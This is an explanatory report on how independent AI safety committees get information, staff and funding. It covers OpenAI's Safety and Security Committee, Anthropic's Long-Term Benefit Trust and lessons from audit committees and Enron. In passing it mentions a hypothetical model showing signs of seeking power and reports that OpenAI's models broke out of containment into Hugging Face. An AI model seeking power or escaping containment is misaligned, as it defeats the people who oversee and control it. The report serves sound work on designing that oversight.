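# Information rights, technical staff and budgets for independent AI safety committees

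## What an independent safety committee is and why it depends on others for information

An independent safety committee oversees the safety decisions of a company developing artificial intelligence (AI). Its members are not among the executives who run the company. Some committees can delay the release of a new AI model or order the company to change its plans, while others only advise. Members usually have other jobs, meet a handful of times a year, and learn most of what they know about the company from the executives they oversee.

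The companies in question develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models in existence at a given time. (A model can stop being a frontier model without changing at all, because better ones have appeared.)

Ordinary company boards have depended on executives in the same way for decades. *Board 3.0* (Gilson and Gordon, 2019), which proposes a redesign of public company boards, traces the current model to a 1976 book by Mel Eisenberg, who wanted part-time independent directors to monitor management. According to Gilson and Gordon, these directors still get their company information from management and end up "thinly informed, under-resourced, and boundedly motivated". Directors of a listed company at least have the share price, which reflects the judgement of many outsiders. There is no comparable signal for the safety of an unreleased AI model, so a safety committee starts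 from a worse position than these boards.

### One release decision

Suppose a developer has nearly finished a new model. A research team has trained it by adjusting its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. During training, the team saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and two checkpoints of the same model can behave differently. A test result therefore applies only to the checkpoint the testers used. A committee member who reads that "the model" passed a test has reason to ask which checkpoint that was and whether the company is about to release it.

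Testers then run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do (such as help someone make a pathogen) or tends to do (such as mislead its user). Each run leaves a transcript, the full record of the model's instructions and everything it wrote and did. The transcript may include a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. Schuett (2023) notes in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that the people who develop a model often run the evaluations during training themselves, though a separate team may test again before release and some developers also hire outside testers.

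According to OpenAI (2025), its internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, and the Safety and Security Committee then oversees major releases and can delay one. The Decoder reported in 2024 that senior management briefs the committee on the evaluations. Before that briefing, a tester has picked out the transcripts that seemed to matter, an author has written them up, the advisory group has condensed the write-up into a recommendation, and an executive has decided how to present it. Even if all of them are honest and competent, the committee sees only what is left after four rounds of selection.

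The company may also have been using the model for some time by then. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before or without any public release. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the most advanced systems to exist first inside the companies that develop them, and think companies will probably keep a growing number of them in-house permanently. If a committee's remit begins with public release, its members may not hear about a model until staff have used it for months, or may never hear about it at all.

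### Three kinds of committee

What members can demand to see depends heavily on where the committee sits.

A committee of the company's own board consists of directors. Under section 141(c)(2) of the *General Corporation Law* of Delaware, the US state whose corporate law governs many AI developers, such a committee can have only directors as members, and the board can delegate nearly all of its powers to it. Few AI developers have documented such a committee for safety. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a comparison of twelve developers' safety policies, gave OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver 90 percent for board-level risk oversight. Anthropic got 25 percent because its board approved the safety policy and received reports on models but had no designated risk committee. The other nine scored 10 percent or less. The scores are based on what companies have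 documented, so a company with an active but undocumented committee would score badly.

A committee can also belong to a nonprofit that controls the company. The committee's members are then directors of the nonprofit. Some may also sit on the company's board, though the structure doesn't require it. Under corporate law, a nonprofit director without a seat on the company's board is an outsider to the company that trains the models.

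The remaining kind is an outside panel, whose members sit on neither board. It might be a council of scientists or a trust with power over some appointments. In the same comparison, Anthropic was the only developer with a clear oversight body outside its board. Google DeepMind's policy mentioned "appropriate corporate governance bodies" but didn't make clear whether they advise or oversee. Anyone judging a panel should settle that question before looking at its membership. Founders can give a panel real power, because Section 141(a) of the Delaware Code allows a company's certificate of incorporation, its founding document, to assign powers of the board to other people.

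### What Delaware law lets a committee member see

An information right is an enforceable entitlement to obtain documents, data, system access or interviews, rather than only what management chooses to send. Delaware gives company directors such a right by default. Under section 220(d) of the Delaware Code, any director may examine the company's books and records, and "other corporate records", for a purpose reasonably related to the position of director. If the company refuses, the director can go to the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, where the company must prove that the purpose is improper.

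This right is strong on paper, and a member of a board committee who wants evaluation transcripts should start with it, but it has limits. In *Mellado v. ACPDO Parent Inc*, David (2023) recommended that the court give a director certain materials that the other directors had received, but refused what the opinion describes as broad, "discovery-like" requests for informal messages among directors and officers. Early worries about a model may well appear in such messages. Giles mentions further exceptions in *Delaware Chancery Reiterates Directors’ Right to Access Corporation Information*. For example, directors can give up access by agreement, and a special committee can keep its lawyers' advice from directors who do not sit on it.

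The larger gap is that section 220(d) covers only records. It gives directors no right to question an engineer, run a new test on a model, or have the company test something it has not yet tested. It also does not specify whether a director may bring a technical expert, although the parallel provision for stockholders expressly covers an "attorney or other agent". The right to records also helps only directors who already know what to ask for.

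Anyone who is not a director of the operating company has much weaker rights to information. A member of an outside panel has no inspection right unless a contract or the company's founding documents grant one. A controlling nonprofit that owns stock is in between, because section 220 also gives rights to stockholders. It must make a written demand under oath, describe its purpose and the records it wants with reasonable particularity, and show that the records relate specifically to that purpose. It can then inspect mostly formal records, such as minutes, annual financial statements, and materials the board received in connection with its actions. The Delaware legislature narrowed these rights in amendments that took effect on March 25, 2025, as the law firm Perkins Coie reported. To inspect anything else, apart from substitutes for certain missing formal records, the stockholder must show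 a compelling need and prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that the specific records are necessary.

For the release decision, the nonprofit can probably obtain the summary that management gave the company's board. The transcripts behind that summary would be harder to get, because the stockholder's right mostly covers what management had already decided to send to the board. A nonprofit with a majority of the votes can usually threaten to remove the company's directors. That threat will get it some information, but it is a clumsy way to request a specific record such as a test log.

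### Why the law is content with a summary

Delaware law also determines how much a director must review. Section 141(e) of the Delaware Code makes directors "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on the company's records and on reports from its officers and employees. The protection extends to reports from outside experts only if the director reasonably believes the matter is within the expert's competence and the expert was chosen with reasonable care. As worded, the section doesn't apply those conditions to officers. A director who relies on management's account of a dangerous-capability test therefore qualifies for protection slightly more easily than one who relies on an outside tester's.

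The rule exists for a sensible reason. *The Rights and Duties of Blockholder Directors* (Laster and Zeberkiewicz, 2014) quotes the Court of Chancery's view that boards consist of people "dedicating less than all of their attention to that role", who cannot run the firm themselves and who instead fulfil their duty by choosing officers, approving plans and monitoring performance. Few people would take the job if every wrong number in an officer's report made the directors liable. But the rule also discourages close safety oversight. A director who reads the summary and believes it in good faith is legally safe. Requesting and reading the transcripts would take days and add little legal protection, and what the director found might make it harder to claim good faith later.

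Courts have pushed the other way to some extent. *Board Overload* (Shapira, Eckstein and Shillo, 2026) describes a revival of the duty of oversight, with judges increasingly criticising boards that gave too little attention to central matters such as product safety. This puts more pressure on boards to put safety on the agenda than to check whether the information they receive about it is right.

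### Four ways information is lost before it reaches the committee

Some of the information a committee needs is never recorded. Developers may not test for a given capability, as Schuett points out, and they could not test for every relevant one. A decision to skip a test may also leave no trace if it was made in conversation. Inspection rights can't help here because there is nothing to inspect, and the committee will have trouble noticing the gap because a report on ten evaluations looks complete even if someone proposed an eleventh.

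In other cases the record exists but nobody passes it on. Schuett imagines an engineer who becomes convinced that a model shows early signs of seeking power, and a research lead who wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. Most withholding probably happens without threats. People at each level of a company decide what is worth the next level's time, and executives may tell a board what they think it wants to hear. Directors who press for more information can lose access to some of it. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Westphal and Khanna in which directors who pushed governance reforms and asked tough questions stopped getting invitations to informal meetings.

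Findings that are reported upward can be softened on the way. Researchers and engineers have strong incentives to ship models quickly, so they may play down a worrying result, "consciously or not" in Schuett's words. The incentive is even stronger when a finding could trigger a pause. Several developers have promised to pause if their safeguards fall short of a model's capabilities, and because a pause would be extremely costly, the people involved have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. Directors elsewhere describe a similar problem. In one survey that Shapira and colleagues report, 42 percent of directors complained that management's briefing notes were not up-front enough about bad news.

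Finally, the information can arrive too late, or there can be too much of it to use. According to practitioner research in the same article, a director of a large company receives about 600 pages before a meeting and spends three to four hours on them, or 18 to 24 seconds a page. In 2024, 57 percent of surveyed directors struggled to identify the key messages in their board materials, up from 50 percent the year before. These figures describe ordinary companies and come from Board Intelligence, which has an interest in the problem because it sells software for preparing board papers. An AI safety committee has a narrower subject and might read more closely, but its material would be harder.

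How soon a committee learns of a safety problem depends partly on how often it meets. Large US companies' boards met 7.7 times on average in 2024, and a typical committee meets about five times a year. A problem that comes up just after a meeting can therefore wait about ten weeks for the next one, unless somebody has a duty to report it sooner. Giving an existing committee responsibility for AI safety does not by itself make it meet more often. When Lockheed Martin gave its governance committee oversight of environmental and social issues in 2018, the committee kept meeting four times a year.

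### The tasks that follow

The remedies for these losses conflict with each other. A committee that insists on more records, more reports from lower-level staff and less polished summaries will have more to read, and Shapira and colleagues review evidence that added information improves decisions only up to a point and then makes them worse. A drafter who grants broad access and does nothing else may leave the committee with too much information instead of too little.

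A committee can't inspect information that was never recorded, so requirements need to specify in advance which evaluations the company must run and on which checkpoints, including those in internal deployment, and which transcripts it must keep. This is most important for a committee that can only inspect.

For information to get past the layers between staff and the committee, the company needs a duty to report certain incidents within a fixed time, whether or not a meeting is due. The committee also needs private sessions with staff or advisers, with no member of management present, so that an engineer with a worry does not have to raise it in front of the research lead.

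Management may give the committee favourable summaries, so the committee needs a second account from someone management did not choose. That account could come from an independent evaluator, an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or safety practices, or from an embedded evaluator, whose staff work inside the developer with access to some internal systems. If the contract gives the developer a redaction right, the power to remove information from the evaluator's report before others see it, the committee may again see only what management allows. Schuett proposes an internal audit team that reports to the board and advises it on how far to trust the executives' risk reports, but concedes that senior management can capture such a team.

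Part-time members cannot read thousands of transcripts, so they need technical staff who can and who work for the committee. They also need a budget that management cannot cut when it dislikes the committee's questions. In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, Congress gave some protections of this kind to audit committees, which oversee company accounts. Delaware's corporate code has no such provisions for safety committees, so a nonprofit committee or an outside panel needs each entitlement written into a charter or contract that management cannot change on its own and that names who can enforce it.

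## What the oversight bodies at OpenAI and Anthropic are entitled to see

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has some of these entitlements in writing, and two state attorneys general negotiated the terms. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects company directors and does not review releases, so its trustees need different information.

### What OpenAI's board was not told before November 2023

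OpenAI wrote its current rules after an earlier board complained that it was not kept informed. On November 17, 2023, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit, which then controlled the whole business, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Altman returned within a week, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

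Helen Toner, one of those three, gave details in May 2024 on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. She said the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and learned of it from Twitter. She also said that Altman had several times given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which made it practically impossible for them to judge whether those processes worked.

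Bret Taylor, the board's new chair, responded for the company by citing a review by the law firm WilmerHale. The firm found that Altman's dismissal resulted from a loss of trust between him and the directors, not from concerns about product safety. Taylor and another director, Larry Summers, added in The Economist that ChatGPT began as a research project built on GPT-3.5, a model that had already been available for more than eight months.

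Both accounts of the launch can be true. Management may have thought ChatGPT raised nothing the board needed to consider, and the directors may still have wanted to know that the company was about to release it to the general public. A duty to notify the committee of every new model would not have covered this launch, so a drafter should also require notice when the company offers an existing model in a new way. Toner and the other directors already had a right to inspect records under Delaware law, but it was of little use for a launch they did not know was coming.

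### The committee's first two forms

OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Altman initially sat on it, alongside the directors Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman (Fortune, 2024), so it was not independent of management. OpenAI said at the time that the committee would make recommendations to the full board.

In September 2024 the board turned the committee into an oversight body without Altman or Taylor. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and the retired general Paul Nakasone joined D'Angelo and Seligman. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), these four would receive leadership's briefings on major releases, regular reports on technical assessments of current and future models, reports on monitoring after release, and "regular engagement" with representatives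 of the safety and security teams.

The list is reasonable, but the company supplies every item on it. OpenAI did not mention any right for the committee to demand a particular record, choose which engineer comes to a meeting, or hire an adviser. A committee with these arrangements depends on management to keep it well briefed.

### The October 2025 agreements: approving and halting releases

OpenAI made firmer commitments when it restructured in October 2025. It moved its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware both secured governance commitments before agreeing not to oppose the deal. The California Attorney General (2025) recorded them in a memorandum of understanding with the nonprofit. The Delaware Department of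 Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises largely the same commitments.

Paragraph 9 of the California memorandum keeps the committee on the nonprofit's board. The committee's role includes "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" of the nonprofit and the companies it controls in developing and deploying models. The company and the nonprofit must also sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. Under paragraph 11, the committee can require mitigation measures, up to halting a release, even when the applicable risk thresholds would permit the release.

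OpenAI's committee can act even when no threshold has been breached, which also affects what it can learn. It can delay a release because there is too little evidence. If it could act only on a breach, it would need evidence of the breach, and management produces most of that evidence.

The scope of the power is less clear because the memorandum doesn't define "safety and security" and ties the approval right to "current practice prior to the Recapitalization", which outsiders cannot observe. If the committee had approved only major public releases, the company could argue that the right covers nothing else. Internal deployment is a particular worry because the oversight role covers "deployment" of any kind, but the only halting power that paragraph 11 spells out is over releases. To stop staff from using a model internally, the committee would have to rely on the general words "mitigation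 measures".

### The chair's observer seat

Under paragraph 10, the committee's chair must be a director of the nonprofit but not of the company. The chair may instead attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees as an observer. The chair also receives everything the company regularly shares with its directors, plus any additional information those directors get about AI safety and security.

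As an observer, the chair hears what directors ask about a release and how executives answer, which minutes rarely record. But under paragraph 10, the chair gets only the information that management gives the board. If the board receives a ten-page summary of an evaluation, so does the chair, and if management never tells the board about a failed test, paragraph 10 doesn't help the chair find out.

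Under the paragraph and Delaware law, the chair lacks a company director's right to inspect records, while most other members of the nonprofit's board have it because they also sit on the company's board. If management has not volunteered a transcript, the chair may have to ask a colleague with closer ties to the company to demand it. The simplest fix would be a contract that gives every committee member a company director's inspection rights, even if the member is not a director.

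### Access to models, employees and resources

Paragraph 13 comes closest to a right to see information that management has not volunteered. The company must give the nonprofit, free of charge, the personnel and resources it reasonably requires for its mission. These include advanced research, intellectual property, AI models and related tools, and the company's employees. If the two sides disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit board decides. The agreement cannot end without the nonprofit's written consent.

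Under those terms, the nonprofit could ask on the committee's behalf for access to a particular checkpoint, a meeting with the engineer who tested it, and two company researchers to rerun the test. Without the tie-break, management could defeat such a request simply by calling it unreasonable.

The nonprofit holds this right, not the committee, and the nonprofit's board decides how to divide the help between safety oversight and running a charity. Paragraph 13 of the memorandum doesn't mention the committee, so the advocacy website *OpenAI Report Card* overstates the memorandum when it describes it as requiring the nonprofit to staff and resource the committee properly.

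According to the same website, the nonprofit's board has 11 directors, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. In a dispute over resources, most of the people making the final decision would therefore owe duties to both sides. Paragraph 8 offers some protection because it requires company directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. It is unclear whether lending the committee five engineers would count as such an issue.

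Any staff the company lent would know the systems well, but they would remain its employees. Management would still control their pay and careers, so they might hesitate to write a harsh report about managers they would return to. The memorandum does not set a budget or headcount for the committee or give it a right to hire outside experts.

The attorney general's office got clearer terms for itself. Under paragraph 20, the attorney general may retain experts "in his/her sole discretion" to help review certain major transactions, such as a change of control, and the nonprofit must pay the reasonable cost when invoiced. The office may also request information material to its review and must receive it promptly. A drafter could adapt this paragraph for a safety committee with few changes, replacing the transactions with releases, large training runs and internal deployments.

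### Which documents remain unpublished

The memorandum leaves much of the detail to three other documents. OpenAI had not published any of them by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring and now monitors it.

| Document | What it should settle | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit board's written consent of September 15, 2024 | The committee's powers | A passage quoted in the memorandum |
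| The contract on the approval right | Which company actions need the committee's approval | That the attorney general must promptly receive the contract and any material amendments |
| The Support and Services Agreement | Which staff, systems and other resources the nonprofit can have | The outline in paragraph 13 |

The Not For Private Gain coalition had raised the problem a year earlier. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the approval rights the most important improvement on OpenAI's original plan, which would have given the nonprofit no oversight role, but described the powers as "either under-defined or further defined in nonpublic documents". The unpublished documents may be stronger than the outline and may, for instance, set a deadline for answering the committee's requests. Until OpenAI publishes them, nobody outside can check, and other developers cannot copy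 them.

OpenAI reportedly plans to go public in 2027 or sooner, and the coalition wants it to confirm that the committee's contractual rights will survive the offering. The nonprofit must notify the California attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority, but it does not need the attorney general's permission. A change that breached the memorandum could still end up in court.

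Enforcement also depends on the attorney general. The memorandum is between that office and the nonprofit, and disputes between them go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The safety committee is not a party. Nor is it included in the attorney general's regular meetings under paragraph 18, which are with the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year and with senior company staff every quarter. A safety committee member who could not get a record would have no scheduled chance to tell the attorney general, the official best placed to help. Adding the safety committee's chair to those meetings would take almost no effort.

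### What the committee has done with its powers

Kolter described the committee's work in testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also asked many other times for information or more data before its final review, which also delayed the model. He said the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority.

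These requests for data suggest that a committee can use an approval right to obtain information. Management wants to release a model but cannot until the committee finishes its review, so it has a strong reason to produce the missing data quickly. The committee does not have to go to court or argue about the meaning of "books and records". For a drafter with limited bargaining power, a clause that starts the review period only once the committee has what it asked for may be more useful than a long list of documents the committee is entitled to see.

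The committee has this leverage only while management is waiting for its approval. During training or internal use of a model, there may be no pending decision to delay. For example, the coalition could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier containment failures before OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

The testimony is also short on detail, and the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Two formal requests could mean that management usually fixes problems before they reach the committee, or that the committee rarely disagrees. To tell these apart, an outsider would need to know how many models the committee reviewed, what it asked for each time, and whether the answers changed anything.

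### Who works for the committee

Not For Private Gain found no public evidence, as of September 2026, that OpenAI's nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The nonprofit had no full-time employees until March 2026 and still had no chief executive. Its announced hires were for grantmaking and general operations. Inside Philanthropy also describes the staff as hired to run the nonprofit's programs.

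The finding could miss any employees the company lent to the committee under paragraph 13, because they would not appear among the nonprofit's hires and OpenAI might never have announced them. The coalition has also criticized the restructuring, though here it claims only that public evidence is missing.

Asked in testimony at the trial whether any of the nonprofit's staff worked on AI safety research, Taylor, who chairs both boards, indicated that none did. Taylor described research and safety as the company's job and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". A committee can oversee a developer without its own research laboratory, so the answer doesn't prove that the committee lacks staff. But "grantmaking organization" is a strange description of a body that had promised two attorneys general it would oversee the company's safety decisions. If Taylor thinks of the nonprofit mainly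 as a grantmaker, its board may not give oversight staff much priority when it sets a budget.

The nonprofit could afford a committee staff. It had $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a tax filing cited in a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Nearly all of that was equity in OpenAI and rights to more shares, which the nonprofit cannot spend like cash, and it had begun the year with only about $14 million on hand. But by March 2026 it had pledged $1 billion in grants over the following year (Fortune, 2026). A committee staff costing $10 million a year would add one percent to that.

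The committee has no visible staff of its own, so it may have to piece together a second account from other people. Potential sources include the four outside organisations in the pilot described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The pilot began in November 2026, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that it appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. The committee also hears from former employees such as Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who worked on safety and addressed the letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the committee after OpenAI dismissed them in October 2026.

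### Christiano's appointment

On September 9, 2026, after the coalition's report, Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the committee. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. He also founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and has evaluated frontier models for the US government. His appointment, about six weeks before the deadline in the agreements, gave the nonprofit's board a second member who does not sit on the company's board.

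It also gave the committee a second member, after Kolter, who can read an evaluation transcript and tell what is missing from it. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano, the new member, put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years, and judged that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. Someone with those views is unlikely to accept a reassuring summary without questions. But technical skill does not by itself give a member access to files, and one more part-time member cannot replace staff who can spend weeks on a single model.

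Christiano's access to company information is less certain than Kolter's. The OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano would be a non-voting observer on the company's board. The California memorandum grants only the committee's chair the right to the information that directors receive, so Christiano's right to that information depends on terms that OpenAI has not announced.

A footnote to the announcement, which has caused some confusion, says that "As a Senior Technical Advisor, Paul will recuse himself from all OpenAI-related matters". The recusal also covers all model evaluations. Senior adviser is Christiano's title at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests frontier models, so the recusal probably applies to that job. A committee member recused from all OpenAI matters would have nothing to do. If so, Christiano can take a full part in the committee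 but cannot use his government post to learn what official testers found in OpenAI's models.

Christiano also wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but outsiders cannot yet verify the committee's resources.

### The annual mission report

One possible source of evidence is the report showing progress toward its mission that the company must publish at least once a year under paragraph 17. No report had appeared when Not For Private Gain reviewed the agreements in September 2026, before the first anniversary of the restructuring in late October. Paragraph 17 does not require the report to mention the committee, so the company could comply with a report about medical research and free access to ChatGPT.

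The coalition asked for much more. It asked how the company interprets "safety and security", when the committee had delayed or halted releases, and how the committee had learned of particular incidents. It also asked what funding, personnel and technology the company had provided, with specific numbers so that readers could track the support from year to year. Finally, it asked whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyers, which matters because a committee in a dispute with management cannot safely rely on management's counsel. A drafter can list such items in the reporting duty so that disclosure does not depend on the company's goodwill.

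### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect some of the company's directors. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trust's share of the board would grow to a majority. The trustees don't vote on whether to release a model, so unlike OpenAI's committee, they can't withhold approval while they wait for more data.

The stock also came with a right to be notified of certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. That would cover a merger, for example, but it would be a stretch to apply it to an ordinary model release or a worrying evaluation. The right to notice of an action also does not include the evidence behind it.

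Anthropic promised the trustees more safety information in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities. Under the 2024 version, the chief executive and a designated officer decided whether a model's safeguards were sufficient. Before going ahead, they were to share the decision with the board and the trust, along with the underlying report and any internal and external feedback on it. The feedback is the most useful part for an overseer because it can show that someone inside the company disagreed. But the board could change the policy after consulting the trustees, so the promise is weaker than a term in a contract or in the company's founding documents.

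Trustees could also get information indirectly through the directors they elect, who can inspect company records under Delaware law. However, these directors may not be free to pass on alarming findings, because directors generally have to keep company information confidential. The trust's terms should therefore state what they may share with the trustees and when. The trust could also inspect records itself as a stockholder, though Delaware gives stockholders a narrower inspection right than directors.

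Because the trustees judge directors more than models, they could work with less technical detail than OpenAI's committee needs. They would want to know whether the board asked for the results of a dangerous-capability test, whether it received them before the release, and how it responded to any bad results. They should not have to learn this only from the directors they are judging. A small staff or an outside adviser could compare the board's papers with the original test results, and the trust needs secure funding to pay for one.

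### Other developers

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, all low scorers in the 2025 comparison of safety policies, have documented much less about board-level oversight of risk than OpenAI and Anthropic have.

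## What audit committees show about access, advisers and funding

OpenAI's safety committee has no published budget and no published right to hire its own experts. US law gives both to a similar body, the audit committee, which is made up of outside directors and oversees a listed company's financial accounts. Management prepares the accounts. An outside accounting firm, the auditor, then checks them and gives an opinion on whether they fairly present the company's finances. The committee supervises the auditor and questions management about the results.

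Audit committee members are part-time too, and the executives they oversee know the material better and would usually prefer a clean audit. Congress tried to fix these problems in 2002, so researchers have had more than two decades to study how well its changes work.

### What the US rules require

Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 directed the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, to bar exchanges from listing companies whose audit committees lack certain powers. The SEC did so in a 2003 release, *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees*, which created Rule 10A-3. The rule's current text is in the Code of Federal Regulations under *Listing standards relating to audit committees*.

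Under Rule 10A-3, the audit committee appoints the auditor, sets its pay, oversees its work and resolves disagreements between the auditor and management. The auditor must report directly to the committee. If management softens bad news, the committee can compare management's account with one from a firm that management has no formal power to dismiss.

The committee must also set up procedures for handling complaints about accounting, including a way for employees to raise concerns confidentially and anonymously. An accountant can then reach the committee even if their boss withholds a problem from it. But the rule sets no deadline for passing complaints on and doesn't specify who reads them first. If the committee leaves those details to management, it may receive only a quarterly count of complaints.

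When material is too long or technical for part-time members, the committee can engage "independent counsel and other advisers, as it determines necessary", and management cannot veto the decision. The company must provide "appropriate funding, as determined by the audit committee" for the auditor and the advisers. If the committee did not determine the funding, management could accept its right to hire an expert and then refuse to pay.

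The statute, in the U.S. Code, covers funding only for the auditor and advisers. The SEC's rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations, adds the committee's ordinary administrative expenses. Neither text plainly covers a permanent technical staff. A safety committee probably needs such a staff more than an audit committee does, so its charter should mention staff expressly.

Under a New York Stock Exchange rule reproduced in an exhibit published by the SEC, the committee must also meet separately and periodically with management, the company's internal auditors and the outside auditor. According to the exchange's commentary, separate sessions may bring up more issues than joint ones. Scheduling them regularly probably helps too, because if private sessions happened only on request, management would take a request as a sign that something was wrong.

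Rule 10A-3 gives audit committees no right to inspect documents or question employees. They don't need one because every member must be a director of the company, and directors already have inspection rights under state law. A nonprofit's committee or an outside panel that copied the rule word for word would get money and advisers but no access.

The rule also does not cover information that nobody recorded. A separate federal law requires listed companies to keep books that accurately reflect their transactions in reasonable detail, so failing to record a payment is itself a violation. For a safety committee, a comparable duty to record evaluations has to come from another source, such as its charter.

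Enforcement is simpler than under OpenAI's arrangements. A company that breaks the rule can lose its stock market listing if it doesn't correct the problem, so the committee doesn't have to sue anyone. The company must also promptly notify the exchange once an executive officer learns of a material breach.

### What Enron's directors knew

The energy company Enron, then the seventh-largest listed company in the United States, went bankrupt in December 2001. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reviewed more than a million pages of subpoenaed documents and interviewed 13 current and former Enron directors. Its report, *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), shows in unusual detail what the audit committee saw before the company collapsed.

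Enron's audit committee appeared well qualified. Its chair, Robert Jaedicke, was a former accounting professor and dean emeritus of Stanford's business school, and another member was a chartered accountant. In February 1999 the company's auditor, Arthur Andersen, gave the committee a one-page sheet that rated the risk of Enron's main accounting issues, with at least one "high" rating for each. The lead partner wrote in notes for the meeting that many of the practices "push limits", and a colleague's lawyer later confirmed that the auditors had told the committee this. None of the directors objected or asked for a second opinion. Andersen gave similar briefings once or twice a year until 2001.

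Jaedicke testified that he did not remember hearing "push limits". He said that when the committee asked Andersen about the transactions, even in executive session, the auditors usually said they were comfortable with them. Andersen was facing criminal charges over its Enron work by then and had an interest in showing that it had warned the board. The one-page sheet supports Andersen's account and, in a way, Jaedicke's too. The auditors rated the accounting as risky but approved it anyway, and the directors seem to have paid attention to the approval. A safety committee could easily do the same with a report that rates a model's capabilities as high-risk and its safeguards as adequate.

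Private sessions did not solve the problem either. Enron's audit committee offered its auditor, Andersen, time without management present. On February 5, 2001, fourteen senior Andersen partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. They discussed the conflicts of interest of Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer, who ran private partnerships that did business with Enron, and decided to keep the client. Andersen briefed the audit committee again a week later, yet none of the directors the subcommittee interviewed could recall Andersen ever objecting to a particular transaction. Andersen also sold Enron consulting and internal audit services, and meeting without management did not remove the risk of losing Enron's business.

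The committee's review of Fastow's partnerships is the clearest case of directors not using access they already had. The board had approved the partnerships on the understanding that others would check the deals, and the audit committee was to review the deals once a year. In February 2000 the committee received one page listing eight deals, each described in ten words or fewer, and spent 15 to 30 minutes on it with the chief accounting officer. The following year it spent about the same time on a two-page list of twelve.

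Each deal was supposed to have approval sheets, usually a few pages long, signed by senior executives. No committee member ever asked for one. Some deals had no sheets and others lacked signatures, so just asking for them would have exposed a problem. The 2001 list also included "Raptors I, II, III, IV", a group of transactions that later contributed to Enron's collapse. The directors have always maintained that they knew of only three Raptors.

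The committee had nobody whose job was to fetch and read the sheets, so more inspection rights would not have helped. One analyst working for the committee could probably have done that work in a few days.

Enron's directors were right that management withheld some information from them. In August 2001 an employee, Sherron Watkins, wrote to the chairman, Kenneth Lay, that she feared the company would "implode" in accounting scandals. The outside directors heard in October that an anonymous employee had raised concerns. Enron's regular outside law firm, Vinson & Elkins, told them that its preliminary investigation had found nothing worth pursuing. The directors did not see the letter or the firm's report on it until Enron had begun to collapse.

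Rule 10A-3 might have helped here. An employee like Watkins could now send a warning through a channel that the audit committee designed, and the committee could hire a law firm that did not depend on management for work. Both remedies would still work only if directors wanted to know about problems, and none of the directors in this case asked who had written the letter.

All 13 directors denied that the board had failed in its oversight. Herbert Winokur, who chaired the finance committee, called a directorship a "part-time job" and said directors could not fix problems that others had concealed from them. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations accepted that management had sometimes misled the board, but found that the board had "knowingly allowed" high-risk accounting. The subcommittee had the benefit of hindsight, and a "high" on a one-page sheet must have looked less alarming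 in 1999 than in 2002, but the directors did not need hindsight to ask for an approval sheet.

Their pay may have made Enron's directors less inclined to ask questions. Enron valued it in 2000 at about $350,000 each, more than twice the average at large US companies, and much of it was in stock and options. Rule 10A-3 now bars audit committee members from taking consulting fees from the company, but it doesn't limit what they earn as directors. A safety committee whose members hold the developer's stock would have a similar problem.

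### What changed after the reforms

Interviews with auditors suggest that the reforms improved audit committees without giving them full control. Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright (2010), in *Corporate Governance in the Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Era*, interviewed 30 managers and partners from three of the four largest accounting firms and compared their answers with a similar study from 1999–2000. The auditors described committees that were substantially more active, expert and powerful than before. But many of them still saw management as a key influence on decisions to hire or dismiss the auditor, although Congress had given those decisions to the committee in 2002.

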